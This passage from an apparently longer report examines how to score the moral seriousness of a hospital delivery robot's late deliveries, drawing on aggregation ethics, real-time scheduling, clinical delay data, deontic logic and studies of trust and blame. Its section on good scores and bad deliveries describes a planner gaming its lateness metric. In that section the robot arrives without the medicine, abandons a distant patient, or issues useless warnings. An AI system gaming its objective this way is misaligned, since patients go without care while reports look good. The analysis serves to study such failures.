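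Zhang objects that a lottery weighted by numbers would also let the additional person make a difference. The tie-breaking argument also doesn't explain why the case for the larger group gets stronger as the group grows. Zhang's solution is to distinguish the reasons for adopting a rule from its content. Each person may have their own reasons, such as wanting equal consideration, to accept a rule that sometimes counts numbers.

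### Counting only comparable burdens

*How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve, 2014) defends a principle of this kind, Aggregate Relevant Claims. Under it, we should save many people from being permanently bedridden rather than one from death, but save one from death rather than any number from a very minor harm. *On Limited Aggregation* sets out the principle in steps. A person's claim to help is stronger the more they would gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. A claim is relevant if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. We then add up the relevant claims and help the side with the larger total.

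To apply this to the robot, suppose a claim's strength is the number of minutes a patient would save. The patient whose delivery is 20 minutes late under plan X would save 14 minutes under plan Y. Each of the other three would save 6 minutes under plan X. If a claim must be at least a third as strong as the strongest competing claim, the three 6-minute claims count and total 18 minutes, so plan X wins. If the threshold is a half, they do not count, and plan Y wins. The principle does not specify a threshold, so someone has to choose one.

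Adding only some of the claims can also produce inconsistent results. The philosopher Joe Horton showed that when two separate choices are combined into one, the two groups that lose separately can together beat the two that win. Hart discusses this objection in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*.

This can happen with a threshold of a half. On the north ward, the robot can save three patients 8 minutes each or one patient 14 minutes. The three 8-minute claims are relevant, because 8 is more than half of 14, and they add up to 24, so the three patients win. On the south ward, the robot can save one patient 22 minutes or another 20, and the patient who would be saved 22 minutes wins. Suppose the robot must instead choose between helping both winning groups and helping both losing groups. The 8-minute claims are less than half of the opposing 20-minute claim, so they no longer count,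 and the winners' total falls to 22. The losers' claims both count and add up to 34, so the losers win, although helping them saves 34 minutes instead of 46.

Hart argues that any view of this kind will sometimes have such results, but that they are not a good enough reason to reject it. In a hospital, such a result could mean that the same patients get different treatment depending on whether the robot plans each ward separately or both together.

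## How the seriousness of a delay changes with time

The rules for combining delays all use minutes. Four waits of 6 minutes add up to 24 minutes, but that total reflects the harm to the patients only if every minute is equally harmful. The moral weight of a delay, meaning how serious a breach of the obligation it is, may jump at the deadline, build up slowly or stop growing after a while. We can therefore treat moral weight as a function of lateness and ask what shape the function has.

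### Five shapes

In each case, the medicine is due at minute 30 and arrives L minutes late. The points are made up, but they put the cases on one scale.

1. *A single step.* A sedative has to calm a patient before a scan that starts at minute 30. If it is late, the hospital cancels the scan, and it makes no difference whether the sedative comes at minute 31 or minute 50. Any delay scores 100.
2. *Steady growth.* A patient in constant pain is waiting for a painkiller. Each minute adds the same amount of pain, so the delay scores 2L.
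3. *Accelerating harm.* A patient with low blood sugar is waiting for glucose. The first few minutes bring only shakiness, but later ones may bring a seizure. The delay scores L²/4.
4. *Harm that levels off.* A clot has cut off the blood supply to part of a patient's heart, and half of the muscle still alive there dies every five minutes. The delay scores 100 × (1 − 2^(−L/5)), which approaches 100 as less and less muscle is left to save.
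5. *Late is worse than never.* The next dose of a drug is due at minute 60, and two doses less than 15 minutes apart amount to an overdose. The delay scores 2L up to minute 45 and 100 after that. Skipping the dose scores 35. Leaflets that come with medicines often advise patients to skip a missed dose if the next one is nearly due.

| Shape | 1 minute late | 10 minutes late | 20 minutes late | Never |
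|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Steady growth | 2 | 20 | 40 | keeps growing |
| Accelerating | 0.25 | 25 | 100 | keeps growing |
| Levelling off | 13 | 75 | 94 | 100 |
| Late worse than never | 2 | 20 | 100 | 35 |

Lateness, the TWTL relaxation τ and the time robustness η⁺ all change by one unit per minute of delay, so they match the growth in harm only for the painkiller. For a single delivery of glucose or the clot drug, they still rank delays correctly, because more delay always means more harm. For the sedative, they give different scores to delays that are equally serious. For the repeated dose, they wrongly rank a delivery at minute 50 above no delivery.

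The shape matters more when the robot has to choose between patients. Suppose two patients need the same drug, one delivery is running 5 minutes late and the other 20, and the robot can make up 5 minutes on only one of them. For painkillers, either choice saves 10 points. For glucose, helping the patient with the longer delay saves about 44 points, while helping the other saves about 6. For the clot drug, the robot should help the patient with the shorter delay, which saves 50 points, compared with about 6 for the other patient. A planner that counts only minutes scores both choices equally in all three cases.

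### Time-value functions

Researchers in real-time computing have had a way to write down such shapes since the 1980s. In *A Time-Driven Scheduling Model for Real-Time Systems*, Jensen, Locke and Tokuda (1985) assume that the value to the system of completing a task depends on when the task is completed. They built a simulator and compared standard scheduling methods, such as "earliest deadline first" and "first come, first served", by the total value each produced. According to *History of the Time/Utility Function, Utility Accrual Paradigm*, Jensen devised the method in 1975 for a missile-defence radar in North Dakota, but the radar's parent system shut down the following year, before anyone could use his scheduler on it.

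A time-value function, now more often called a time/utility function, assigns a value to each completion time. An ordinary deadline is the special case in which the value stays constant until the deadline and then drops in a single step. Ravindran, Li and colleagues (2004), in *Adaptive Time-Critical Resource Management Using Time/Utility Functions*, give two reasons why a deadline alone is not enough. A deadline gives every earlier completion the same value, and it shows how urgent a task is but not how important. For example, a vitamin tablet due in five minutes is more urgent than a heart drug due in twenty, but the heart drug is more important. A time-value function shows urgency by when the value drops and importance by the height of the curve.

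Audsley and Burns, in *Real-Time System Scheduling*, draw four typical curves. Three of them match the firm, soft and hard deadlines described earlier, and the curve for a hard deadline falls below zero to represent damage. In the fourth, the value starts to fall after the first of three deadlines, stops being positive after the second, and turns into damage after the third. The repeated dose resembles this last curve, since the medicine is most useful up to minute 30, less useful for a while, and harmful after minute 45.

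A late delivery can have a negative value because the delivery itself causes damage, as with the repeated dose, or because the wait does, as with the glucose. Delivering the glucose at minute 50 is still much better than not delivering it. But GUS, one of the algorithms that Ravindran and colleagues describe, stops adding tasks to its schedule when no remaining task would produce positive value, so it abandons the glucose delivery if its value at minute 50 is −100. A designer can prevent this by measuring every value relative to never delivering. If never delivering the glucose causes 400 points of harm and delivering it at minute 50 causes 100, the late delivery is worth +300. For the repeated dose, the same calculation gives 35 − 100 = −65, and GUS rightly leaves it out.

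A deadline can be calculated from a time-value function instead of being given as an input. LBESA, the earliest of these algorithms, defines a task's deadline as the latest time before its value drops below a chosen percentage of the maximum, such as 90%. Suppose the painkiller, the glucose and the clot drug are each worth 100 points if they arrive by minute 30, and lose points equal to the harm from any delay after that. Their 90% deadlines are then 5, 6.3 and 0.8 minutes after minute 30, respectively.

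When there is too much work, LBESA drops the tasks with the lowest value per minute of remaining work until it can finish the others on time. In a hospital, this could mean dropping a heart drug before a vitamin tablet. A heart drug worth 100 that takes 20 minutes to deliver has a value of 5 per minute, while a vitamin tablet worth 30 that takes 5 minutes has a value of 6 per minute. Ravindran and colleagues accept that maximising total value is not always appropriate, because some tasks may matter more regardless of the total.

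In their tests, the choice of algorithm made little difference until the workload reached about 80% of capacity. Above that, LBESA and a related algorithm produced more value than the other three. But these tests take the curves as given. A time-value function can represent any of the five shapes, and someone has to find out which one is right. Ravindran and colleagues report that application designers draw the curves empirically, and list a method for designing them as an open problem. Burns, Prasad and colleagues (2000), in *The meaning and role of value in scheduling flexible real-time systems*, were already surprised by how little attention the subject received.

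### Measured harm from delay

For some medical treatments, researchers can estimate from patient records how harm grows with delay. A well-studied example is defibrillation, an electric shock that can restore a normal rhythm in ventricular fibrillation, when the heart quivers instead of pumping. The review *Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* puts the start of cell injury at 60 to 90 seconds after circulation stops. Irreversible brain injury accelerates after about four minutes if nobody starts chest compressions. This suggests a curve that steepens at first and levels off later, since the risk of death cannot exceed 100%.

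Survival figures often don't show how survival changes as the delay grows. *Automated external cardioversion defibrillation monitoring in cardiac arrest*, a report of a randomized trial, cites earlier figures for patients whose hearts stopped in hospital. Of those who got a shock within three minutes, 38% survived to leave hospital, compared with 21% of those who got one later. A step at three minutes, a straight line or a curve could all produce these two averages.

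The same report cites an estimate that each minute of delay raises the likelihood of death by 7% to 10%. This estimate also fits more than one curve. The table shows three curves that "10% per minute" could describe for a patient who would have a 30% risk of death with an immediate shock.

| Effect of each minute of delay | Risk of death, no delay | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
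| Adds 10 percentage points to the risk of death | 30% | 80% | 100% | Steady, up to the limit |
| Multiplies the risk of death by 1.1 | 30% | 48% | 78% | Accelerating |
| Multiplies the chance of survival by 0.9 | 30% | 59% | 76% | Levelling off |

The highest and lowest figures differ by 32 percentage points after five minutes. To turn such an estimate into a time-value function, a hospital would have to check in the original data which calculation the researchers used.

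The shape of the curve also depends on which harm researchers measure. *Association Between Delay to First Shock and Successful First-Shock Ventricular Fibrillation Termination* uses an Amsterdam registry of 3,723 people who collapsed with ventricular fibrillation outside hospital in front of a witness. It measures the delay from the emergency call and uses defibrillator recordings to check whether the fibrillation had stopped five seconds after the first shock. It had stopped in 93% of patients shocked in under six minutes, but in only 75% at longer delays. So the shock itself works less well after a delay, although doctors often attribute the lower survival to brain damage. A curve based on this modest fall alone would understate the harm, because a patient whose fibrillation stops may still die.

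*Association Between Time to Defibrillation and Survival in Pediatric In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* found no clear effect of delay among 477 children, of whom 179 survived to leave hospital. After adjustment for other differences between the children, each extra minute before the first defibrillation attempt multiplied the chance of survival by 0.99 (95% confidence interval 0.94 to 1.06). The researchers also tested for a curved relationship by adding squared and cubed minutes to their model, but neither term was statistically significant.

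This is weak evidence that delay is harmless. The median delay was one minute among both survivors and non-survivors, and the middle half of the delays ran from zero to three minutes, so few delays were long. If the true figure were 0.94 per minute, a five-minute delay would cut the chance of survival by about a quarter. The registry studies also can't fully separate the effects of delay from the effects of its causes. Someone who collapses in a busy station may get both a faster shock and better help in other ways.

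These studies measure time from the patient's collapse, the loss of a pulse or the call for help, rather than from a deadline. Hospitals do set deadlines for defibrillation, and the trial report cites a registry that classed shocks given after more than two minutes as delayed. A lateness score based on that limit would be zero for a shock at one minute and fifty seconds, though cell injury would already have begun.

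### Penalties written into contracts

The parties to a contract can choose how the seriousness of a delay changes with time. If a contract in English or American law makes time "of the essence", late performance generally entitles the other side to end the contract, even if the delay is short, so the seriousness rises in a single step at the deadline. If time is not of the essence, the other side usually has to accept slightly late performance and can claim compensation for the delay.

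Many building contracts set compensation for delay in advance at a fixed sum per day, often with a limit on the total. Suppose a supplier agrees to pay a hospital $500 for each day that a new robot is late, up to $5,000. The amount owed grows steadily for ten days and then stays at $5,000, so the supplier owes no more for a robot that is forty days late than for one that is ten days late. Courts may refuse to enforce an agreed sum that is far out of proportion to the interest it protects.

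When both sides have agreed to a fixed rate per day of delay, a score that is linear in days is correct because it follows their agreement. The harm itself may not grow linearly, since people also choose fixed rates to avoid arguing about the actual loss. A patient waiting for medicine has usually not agreed to any rate, so this reason for using a linear score doesn't apply.

### Whether the duty outlasts its deadline

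Calling a performance late assumes that it still counts as performance. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, shows when this assumption holds. A common approach, which Broersen and co-authors built on in 2004, combines an obligation with the "until" operator of temporal logic, so that someone must bring about a result before the deadline. In *Characterising Deadlines in Temporal Modal Defeasible Logic*, Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues (2007) object that such a formula does not show what happens after the deadline, when a debtor may still have to pay or there may be nothing left to do.

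They therefore write separate rules for the start of an obligation, its end, its violation and any sanction. One example is an invoice that a customer must pay within 30 days:

- From the day the invoice arrives, the customer has an obligation to pay, with no end date.
- Payment ends the obligation from the next day.
- If the obligation is still in force on day 31, there is a violation.
- A violation may create a second obligation, to pay a fine.

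A customer who pays on day 20 has no obligation from day 21 onward and commits no violation. A customer who has not paid by day 31 is in violation but still owes the money.

A baker's obligation to deliver a wedding cake, by contrast, runs only from the order to the wedding, because the guests have no use for a cake afterwards. If the cake has not come by the wedding, the obligation ends in violation, and the customer may not have to pay.

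An invoice due on day 30 must still be paid after that day, so a customer who pays on day 45 is 15 days late. Lateness here is the length of time the obligation stays in force after the deadline. A baker's duty to deliver a wedding cake ends with the wedding, so the time between the wedding and a later delivery does not measure how long the baker left a duty unperformed. Temporal relaxation treats every deadline like the invoice's. Replacing minute 30 with minute 50 assumes that a delivery at minute 50 is a late version of what the robot owed.

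These rules do not grade the delay, even for a duty that persists after its deadline. They produce one violation on day 31, whether the customer pays on day 32 or day 90. Persistence makes it possible to count the days late, but someone still has to count them and decide how serious the delay is.

Governatori and colleagues also distinguish duties to achieve something once from duties to maintain a state, such as keeping a bank balance positive for 30 days. A maintenance duty by definition ends at its deadline. The robot that had to keep a heart monitor at the bedside from minute 30 to minute 60 had a maintenance duty. If it missed ten minutes, it could not make them up after minute 60, so the natural measure is the time missed.

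The repeated dose combines the two kinds. The duty to give it persists after minute 30 but ends at minute 45, when a duty to give nothing until the next dose begins. This scheme counts prohibitions as maintenance duties. A robot that delivers at minute 50 for immediate use has therefore already failed in the first duty and is now breaking the second, so the failure cannot be expressed as a number of minutes past the first deadline.

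### What kind of scale seriousness needs

Even if a duty persists and its moral weight rises with every minute, a hospital may know only that longer delays are worse, not how much worse. Whether that is enough depends on the comparison the hospital wants to make.

An *ordinal* scale only ranks things. An *interval* scale also makes the differences between values meaningful, as with temperatures in Celsius. A *ratio* scale also has a true zero, so one amount can be twice another. Minutes late form a ratio scale, so a 20-minute delay is twice as long as a 10-minute one, but it is twice as serious only if seriousness is proportional to minutes.

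For one duty, an ordinal scale is often enough. A 20-minute delay still ranks as worse than a 10-minute one if we square the minutes or take their square root. Comparisons between duties can change, though, if each duty has its own scale. A vitamin tablet that is 20 minutes late has a longer delay than glucose that is 6 minutes late. But if the vitamin scores 0.1 points per minute and the glucose scores L²/4, where L is the delay in minutes, the glucose delay is more serious, with 9 points to the vitamin's 2. Both scores still rise with every minute, so the ranking within each duty doesn't change. The STL relaxation score also rescales duties separately.

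If every duty uses the same scale, rescaling keeps single delays in the same order but can change which plan has the lower total. In the earlier example, plan X makes one delivery 20 minutes late, and plan Y makes four deliveries 6 minutes late.

| Weight of a delay of L minutes | Total for plan X | Total for plan Y | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| √L | 4.5 | 9.8 | X |
| L | 20 | 24 | X |
| L² | 400 | 144 | Y |

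The result changes when the exponent on L reaches about 1.15, so a slight acceleration is enough to make one long wait worse than four short ones.

The other rules for combining delays need less information. The worst-case rule compares only the longest delays, so plan Y wins on any scale that is the same for every patient and always counts longer delays as worse. Strict priority never compares delays to different duties, so it needs even less: a ranking of the duties and a ranking of the delays within each. Someone who doubts that seriousness is measurable has a reason to prefer these rules, though both have the drawbacks described earlier.

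### Whether wrongness comes in degrees

Some philosophers deny that one wrong can be worse than another. Some Stoics held that all moral mistakes are equal, because anyone who makes one equally fails to act correctly. Hurka (2019), in *More Seriously Wrong, More Importantly Right*, finds a similar result in one reading of Kant. On that reading, an act is wrong if a world in which everyone acted on the same principle would be contradictory, and contradictions don't come in degrees. A false promise to have lunch would then be as seriously wrong as murder. For late deliveries, such views support the yes-or-no rule.

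Hurka argues that "seriously wrong" comes in degrees, even though "wrong" may not. For comparison, a person is either over six feet tall or not, but someone who is six feet ten is over by much more than someone who is six feet one. Similarly, a delivery is either late or not, but what makes lateness wrong can be present to a greater or lesser extent. We can test a judgement of seriousness by asking how much guilt, blame or punishment the act calls for. These tests are imperfect because the answers also depend on the person's motives and excuses.

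Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, can measure seriousness by the loss of value. In *Consequentialism with Wrongness Depending on the Difficulty of Doing Better*, Gustafsson (2016) compares three acts with results worth 100, 99 and 0. The third seems more wrong than the second because it falls much further short of the best. Norcross (2006) argues that consequentialists should evaluate acts only by degree. In a hospital, that would mean asking how much worse each delivery time is than the best available one, without treating minute 30 as special.

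Hurka compares two measures of how serious a wrong act is when it also does some good. On the *absolute strength* view, seriousness depends only on the strength of the duty that the act violates. On the *gap* view, it is that strength minus the strength of any duty that the act fulfils. If someone who should save ten people from drowning saves only six, so as not to miss a television programme, this is as bad as saving nobody on the absolute strength view. Hurka therefore prefers the gap view for duties to do good.

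For other duties, Hurka leans towards a mixture of the absolute strength view and the gap view. Suppose it is permissible to kill an innocent person only if this saves at least twenty lives, and a doctor kills one to save five. On the absolute strength view, the killing is as serious as failing to save twenty people. On the gap view, it is as serious as failing to save fifteen. If both views have equal weight, it is as serious as failing to save seventeen and a half.

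A late delivery scores differently under these views. Suppose the duty to bring medicine by minute 30 has a strength of 10, and a late delivery fulfils part of it, worth 9 at minute 31 and 4 at minute 50.

| Case | Absolute strength | Gap | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit at minute 31 | 10 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Visit at minute 50 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| No visit | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The absolute strength view behaves like the unit penalty. The gap view gives a curve that starts near zero, like tardiness. Under the mixture, seriousness jumps at the deadline and then grows. This is a sixth shape, which combines the first with one of the others. The mixture would suit a hospital that had promised the patient a delivery by minute 30, if breaking a promise is wrong apart from the harm it does. If the hospital only had a duty to relieve the patient's pain, the gap view would fit better. Hurka admits having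 no decisive argument against using the gap view for everything.

Hurka also rejects measuring the gap as a proportion of the duty. That would make giving someone one sweet instead of two more serious than saving six lives instead of ten, because the first falls short by half and the second by only four tenths. The same objection applies to the STL relaxation score, which measures each delay as a proportion of its window.

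Both the absolute strength view and the gap view need at least an interval scale, and perhaps a ratio scale. Hurka thinks that our intuitions supply a rough scale. We can say, for example, that the duty not to murder is more than ten times as strong as the duty not to break a promise. That may be enough to rank a missed dose of a heart drug above a late vitamin tablet, but it is probably not enough to choose between plans X and Y. That choice depends on whether seriousness grows with the power 1.1 or 1.2 of the minutes of delay, and few people have intuitions that fine.

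## What a lateness number leaves out

Suppose a hospital has found the right penalty curve for a painkiller. Each minute of delay adds two points of harm, so a 20-minute delay scores 40. To test whether those 40 points also measure the moral weight of the delay, we can keep the delay and the pain the same, change the other facts, and see whether the delay becomes more or less serious.

In each of these cases, the medicine is due at minute 30 and arrives at minute 50.

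- *Blocked.* A burst pipe floods the only corridor, and nobody could have foreseen it.
- *Diverted.* The planner first sends the robot to another patient, who needs glucose to prevent a seizure.
- *Badly scheduled.* The hospital allowed 10 minutes for a trip that usually takes 30.
- *Warned.* The schedule is just as bad, but at minute 10 a message tells the patient that the medicine will come at minute 50. The patient can't get a painkiller any other way, so the warning does not reduce the pain.
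- *Agreed.* The schedule is the same again, but at minute 10 a nurse asks whether the robot may come at minute 50, and the patient freely says yes.

All five cases have a tardiness of 20, an η⁺ of −19, a TWTL relaxation of 20 and a harm of 40, but the moral verdicts on them differ.

| Case | Does the delay wrong the patient? | Who is to blame for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | Disputed | Nobody |
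| Diverted | No, but the hospital owes an explanation | Nobody |
| Badly scheduled | Yes | Whoever set the schedule |
| Warned | Yes, but less | Whoever set the schedule |
| Agreed | No | Nobody, though the schedule was still careless |

The flood *excuses* the hospital from blame, because the hospital could not have prevented the delay. Whether the hospital also wronged the patient depends on whether a duty can require the impossible. If so, the hospital broke its duty but has a good excuse. Otherwise, the flood cancelled the duty.

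The other patient's need for glucose is a *justification*, a reason to think the delay was not wrong. The delay was deliberate, and the hospital can say it was right. If the other patient had been waiting for a vitamin tablet, the justification would fail, and the same 20-minute delay would be a serious matter.

A warning doesn't cancel the duty, but it avoids the further wrong of leaving someone in pain with no idea when help will come. The patient's agreement to wait does more than a warning because it changes what the hospital owes. In effect, the patient has relaxed the deadline to minute 50, so the robot is on time. The relaxation score is 20 whether the patient or a program moved the deadline. The agreement must be informed and voluntary, and a patient who thinks that refusing means getting no medicine has not freely agreed to wait.

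### Who answers for a robot's delay

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the Path Model, a psychological account of blame by Bertram Malle and colleagues. In this model, blame depends first on whether someone caused the harm and whether they meant to. If they meant to, their reasons matter; otherwise, blame depends on whether they had an obligation to prevent the harm and could have done so.

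The hospital was obliged to meet the deadline in both the flood and the bad-schedule case, but it was able to do so only in the second. The diversion was intentional, so how to judge it depends on why the people who set up the planner, perhaps months earlier, gave glucose priority over painkillers.

The robot is part of the cause in every case, but it made no promise to the patient and can't make amends. Nguyen and colleagues explain that United States law similarly doesn't treat an AI system as a legal person, so it can't be a defendant or compensate anyone, and responsibility has to go to a person or a company. For a late delivery, that could be the manager who bought too few robots, the engineer who chose the penalty curve or the manufacturer of a faulty motor. Even when none of them is at fault, the hospital owes the patient an explanation because it had a duty to bring the medicine.

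### The case against a single number

Duties are owed to particular people. Suppose the patient in bed 9 has agreed to wait 20 minutes and the patient in bed 4 has not. The total delay is 20 minutes whichever of them waits, but only the patient in bed 4 would have a complaint. If the hospital makes the patient in bed 4 wait, the other patient's agreement does not excuse the delay, and apologizing to the other patient does not make up for it.

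A delay can also show disregard for someone it does not harm. Suppose the planner's settings put patients who never complain last, and one of them sleeps through a 20-minute delay to a vitamin tablet. The patient is no worse off, but could reasonably resent the setting on waking. *Who is responsible?* (2025), a paper on blame for robot errors, draws on a tradition going back to the philosopher P. F. Strawson that treats relationships and feelings such as resentment as central to moral responsibility. Strawson held that we resent other people's indifference to us as well as the injuries they cause. The people who chose the delivery robot's settings may be indifferent in this sense, though the robot itself is not.

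Some missed deadlines cannot be put right later. Suppose the robot is bringing a phone to a patient who wants to call her daughter before an operation at minute 40. If it arrives at minute 50, she is already under anaesthetic. A penalty curve can include a jump at minute 40, but a planner that adds up penalties will still let her miss the call if that spares enough other patients a short wait, even though their shorter waits do not make up for her missed call.

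### Adding the missing facts

Mathematically, a single number can capture what a lateness measure leaves out if it is given more inputs. If someone can consistently rank a finite list of fully described delays from least to most serious, then giving the least serious delay a 1, the next a 2 and so on produces a score that matches every judgement.

The drawback is that someone has to make the moral judgements first, and the number only reflects them. Lateness is just one of its inputs, and some of the others, such as whether a setting shows disregard, are not in any robot's log.

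The formula also needs to give disregard its own points. Multiplying the harm by a factor works for consent, since a factor of zero turns 40 points into none, but it fails for the sleeping patient, because the harm is already zero and stays zero. If disregard gets 30 points, slighting one patient counts the same as 15 minutes of another's pain, and the planner will slight the first patient to spare the second 16 minutes of pain. Someone who thinks the hospital should never make that exchange would have to impose a rule outside the score.

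### Several scores, or fewer comparisons

Another reply is to record the minutes, the harm, the reason, the warning and the patient's agreement separately. This works well for reviewing a delay afterwards, when staff need to understand what happened and may not need to rank it. But a planner has to rank its options, and one plan may have the shorter delay while another has the better reason, so the hospital needs a further rule to choose between them. It could set fixed limits on some of the entries, such as never using a patient's silence as a reason to make them wait, and minimise the minutes within those limits. However, a fixed limit applies even when keeping to it makes things much worse for other patients.

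A lateness score seems safest when used only to compare delays that are alike in other ways, with the same drug, similar patients, the same reason and the same notice. The longer delay is then usually more serious, and the hospital does not have to weigh minutes against other factors. There are exceptions, such as a dose that becomes dangerous if given too close to the next one. A ward could use the score this way to check whether its night-time painkillers are getting later from month to month. The score does not help the robot choose between a painkiller and glucose when the lift breaks down.

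### Good scores and bad deliveries

A measure that describes deliveries well may stop doing so once a planner optimises it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. The formula F[20,30] bedside refers only to the robot's position. Suppose the pharmacy can't release the medicine until minute 45. The robot can drive to the bed without it at minute 30, leave, and come back with it at minute 50. Its tardiness is then 0, even though the patient gets the medicine 20 minutes late.

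Changing the condition to "the patient has the medicine" removes this loophole, but it requires a sensor or a nurse to confirm the delivery, and a busy nurse might confirm it before the patient has the medicine.

People watching a robot can also fail to notice that it failed its task. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, showed people videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a disposable water bottle in the trash. In one video, it threw away a reusable thermos instead and left the bottle on the table. Of the people who saw this video, 42% said the robot had succeeded.

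A planner that optimises a score can also end up abandoning a patient. Under the unit penalty, it always scores better by helping someone whose delivery can still be on time than by finishing a late one. The capped relaxation score had a similar effect from minute 42.

Even a planner that minimizes total tardiness, which keeps growing while a delivery is overdue, can leave one patient waiting forever. Suppose a nearby ward makes a new request every five minutes, each delivery takes five minutes, and each is due as soon as the robot could finish it. A patient on a distant ward needs a delivery that takes 20 minutes. If the robot never goes there, the total grows by five minutes every five minutes. If it does go, it falls four requests behind and can't catch up, so every later delivery to the nearby ward is 20 minutes late. The total then grows by 20 minutes every five minutes, so the planner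 never sends the robot. If the planner squared each delay before adding them up, it would send the robot once the distant delivery was going to be about 40 minutes late.

Adding moral facts to the score creates new loopholes. If delays in blocked corridors score zero, the score won't steer the planner away from the corridor that is blocked most often. If a warning halves the penalty, the planner can warn every patient of a long delay, which makes the warnings useless. If a patient's agreement cancels the penalty, staff have a reason to press patients to agree.

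### Annoyance and satisfaction

Experiments might show how much people mind a robot's delay, but annoyance, trust and moral judgement are different reactions. A justified delay can still annoy someone, and people can stop relying on a slow robot without thinking that anyone did wrong.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Hey, Robot! Don't Cut in Line*, asked 30 people to order an item that a delivery robot would bring to their office. For the last 35 seconds of each delivery, participants saw either a video from the robot's viewpoint as it waited for a lift or a plain progress display. They then rated the speed of the service from 1 to 7, with 7 the fastest. The average rating was between 5.26 and 5.74 with a video and 4.40 with the progress display, although the wait was the same. What participants saw accounted for about a quarter of the variation in ratings, after allowing for differences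 between people (partial η² = 0.25). Ratings did not clearly differ between videos of the robot pushing in and videos of it letting someone else go first.

The same people also queued beside the robot for the lift. They rated the speed at 3.07 when the robot cut in front of them and 5.51 when it kept to the order of arrival (partial η² = 0.42 across the three behaviours tested). Part of this gap may reflect a real delay, because the robot took the lift first when it cut in.

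*To Err Is Human(-oid)*, by Choi, Mattila and Bolton, examined slow and inattentive service by robots in hotels and restaurants. In one test, 205 people watched an animated hotel check-in. An apology raised average satisfaction from 3.58 to 4.51 when the robot looked human, but made no significant difference when the robot did not look human (3.83 without an apology and 3.69 with one). In another test, 189 people watched a restaurant scene in which some of the robots explained that there had been a power cut. The explanation raised average satisfaction from 3.59 to 5.04 for the humanlike robot, but only from 4.38 to 4.46 for the non-humanlike one.

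A power cut is an equally good excuse for both robots, so satisfaction is a poor measure of an excuse's quality. In a third test, with 212 people, an apology from a human employee raised satisfaction from 3.42 to 4.61 after poor service from the less humanlike robot. That fits the idea that an apology should come from someone who can answer for the delay, though participants were not asked about responsibility.

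### Trust

Maehigashi and Yamada (2023), in *Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction*, varied waiting time directly. Participants identified emotions in photographs of faces. Before each answer, a partner announced how long it would need, from 1 to 20 seconds, and the participant chose whether to let it answer. Trust was lower when waits were longer, both in an online experiment with 100 people (β = −0.73) and in a face-to-face one with 19 students and a small robot (β = −0.26). β is the change in trust, in standard deviations, when the wait increases by one standard deviation.

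The two figures are hard to compare because Maehigashi and Yamada calculated them from group averages. Each average covered about 15 people online and about four in the laboratory. Averaging over more people reduces random variation, which makes β larger. The robot was also slow rather than late, because it had no deadline.

Violette and colleagues' experiment comes closer to comparing "late" with "never". Its 326 participants bet money on either the robot arm succeeding or a coin toss, and stated their confidence, which gave a score from −5 to 5. When the arm froze for 15 seconds and then gave up, the average score fell by 2.46 (standard error 0.87). When it froze and then finished the task, the score rose by 1.60 (0.70), similar to the rise of 1.31 (0.71) after a success without a freeze. So the delay did not detectably reduce the rise in score when the robot finished. But the bets were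 only on whether it would finish, and participants lost nothing if it was slow.

The reason for a failure can also matter. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025), 44 students followed a virtual guide through an area with hidden explosives. After a harmless explosion just ahead of them, the guide said either that its sensor had failed or that it had chosen the quickest route despite the danger. Each student heard both explanations, on separate missions, and rated the guide from 1 to 5.

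| Rating | Before and after "my sensor failed" | Before and after "I chose the quickest route" |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | 2.4 → 3.0 | 2.4 → 2.8 |
| Benevolence | 3.1 → 3.8 | 3.2 → 2.7 |
| Integrity | 3.0 → 3.8 | 3.1 → 3.2 |

The guide seemed less benevolent after it explained its choice. A hospital that truthfully tells a patient "we helped someone else first" might therefore lose more trust than one that blames a fault, even if its choice was right. Kox and colleagues found no difference between human and robot guides, but with 22 students in each group, they could easily have missed a small difference.

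*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) has the setting most like the medicine example. Participants choose whether to let a robot take medicine to patients' rooms on its own or steer it themselves. On its own, the robot succeeds 75% of the time, and after a failure it gives an explanation, an apology with a promise, or a denial. The experiment treats each delivery as a success or a failure, as the yes-or-no rule does.

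### Blame

People sometimes blame robots. The University of Washington's *robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012) describes a scavenger hunt in which a humanoid robot miscounted the objects people had found and denied them a $20 prize. In interviews, 65% of them said the robot was at least partly to blame.

van der Woerdt and Haselager (2019), in *When robots appear to have a mind*, tested whether blame depends on apparent effort. Their 63 participants saw a small humanoid robot fail at seven tasks, either because it seemed unable to do them or because it seemed not to try. For example, it either dropped a toy on the way to a box or threw it away. Average blame on a five-point scale was 1.55 for inability and 2.04 for lack of effort (η² = 0.086, or about 9% of the variation). This resembles the contrast between a blocked robot and one that neglects a patient.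 However, the difference disappeared after van der Woerdt and Haselager controlled for how predictable the robot seemed, so surprise may explain it. Both scores were also near the bottom of the scale.

Blaming the robot does not always reduce the blame on people. In Dawtry and Callan (2023), *Hazardous machinery*, 145 people read short accounts of accidents that involved either "an autonomous robot" or "a machine". They blamed the robot more than the machine by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.43). Their blame of the manager responsible for safety differed by only 0.03 points (−0.08 to 0.15).

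Those participants rated the robot and the manager separately. Nguyen and colleagues instead asked 199 mock jurors to divide fault by percentage in stories about harm from generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. About 36% gave some fault to the AI itself. They then learned that the AI could not bear any fault and divided it again. Blame moved to the victim or the person using the AI in 27% to 73% of the cases where jurors had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation. If people reacted to a late robot in the same way, some of the blame would move to the patient or the nurse, even if the hospital's schedule was at fault.

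A delivery time is also a kind of promise, and people may punish a robot for breaking one. *I dont believe you* (2019) reports a competitive game in which a robot broke a promise to 82 participants. They were significantly more likely to retaliate when the robot described the breach as a matter of integrity rather than competence and then denied responsibility.

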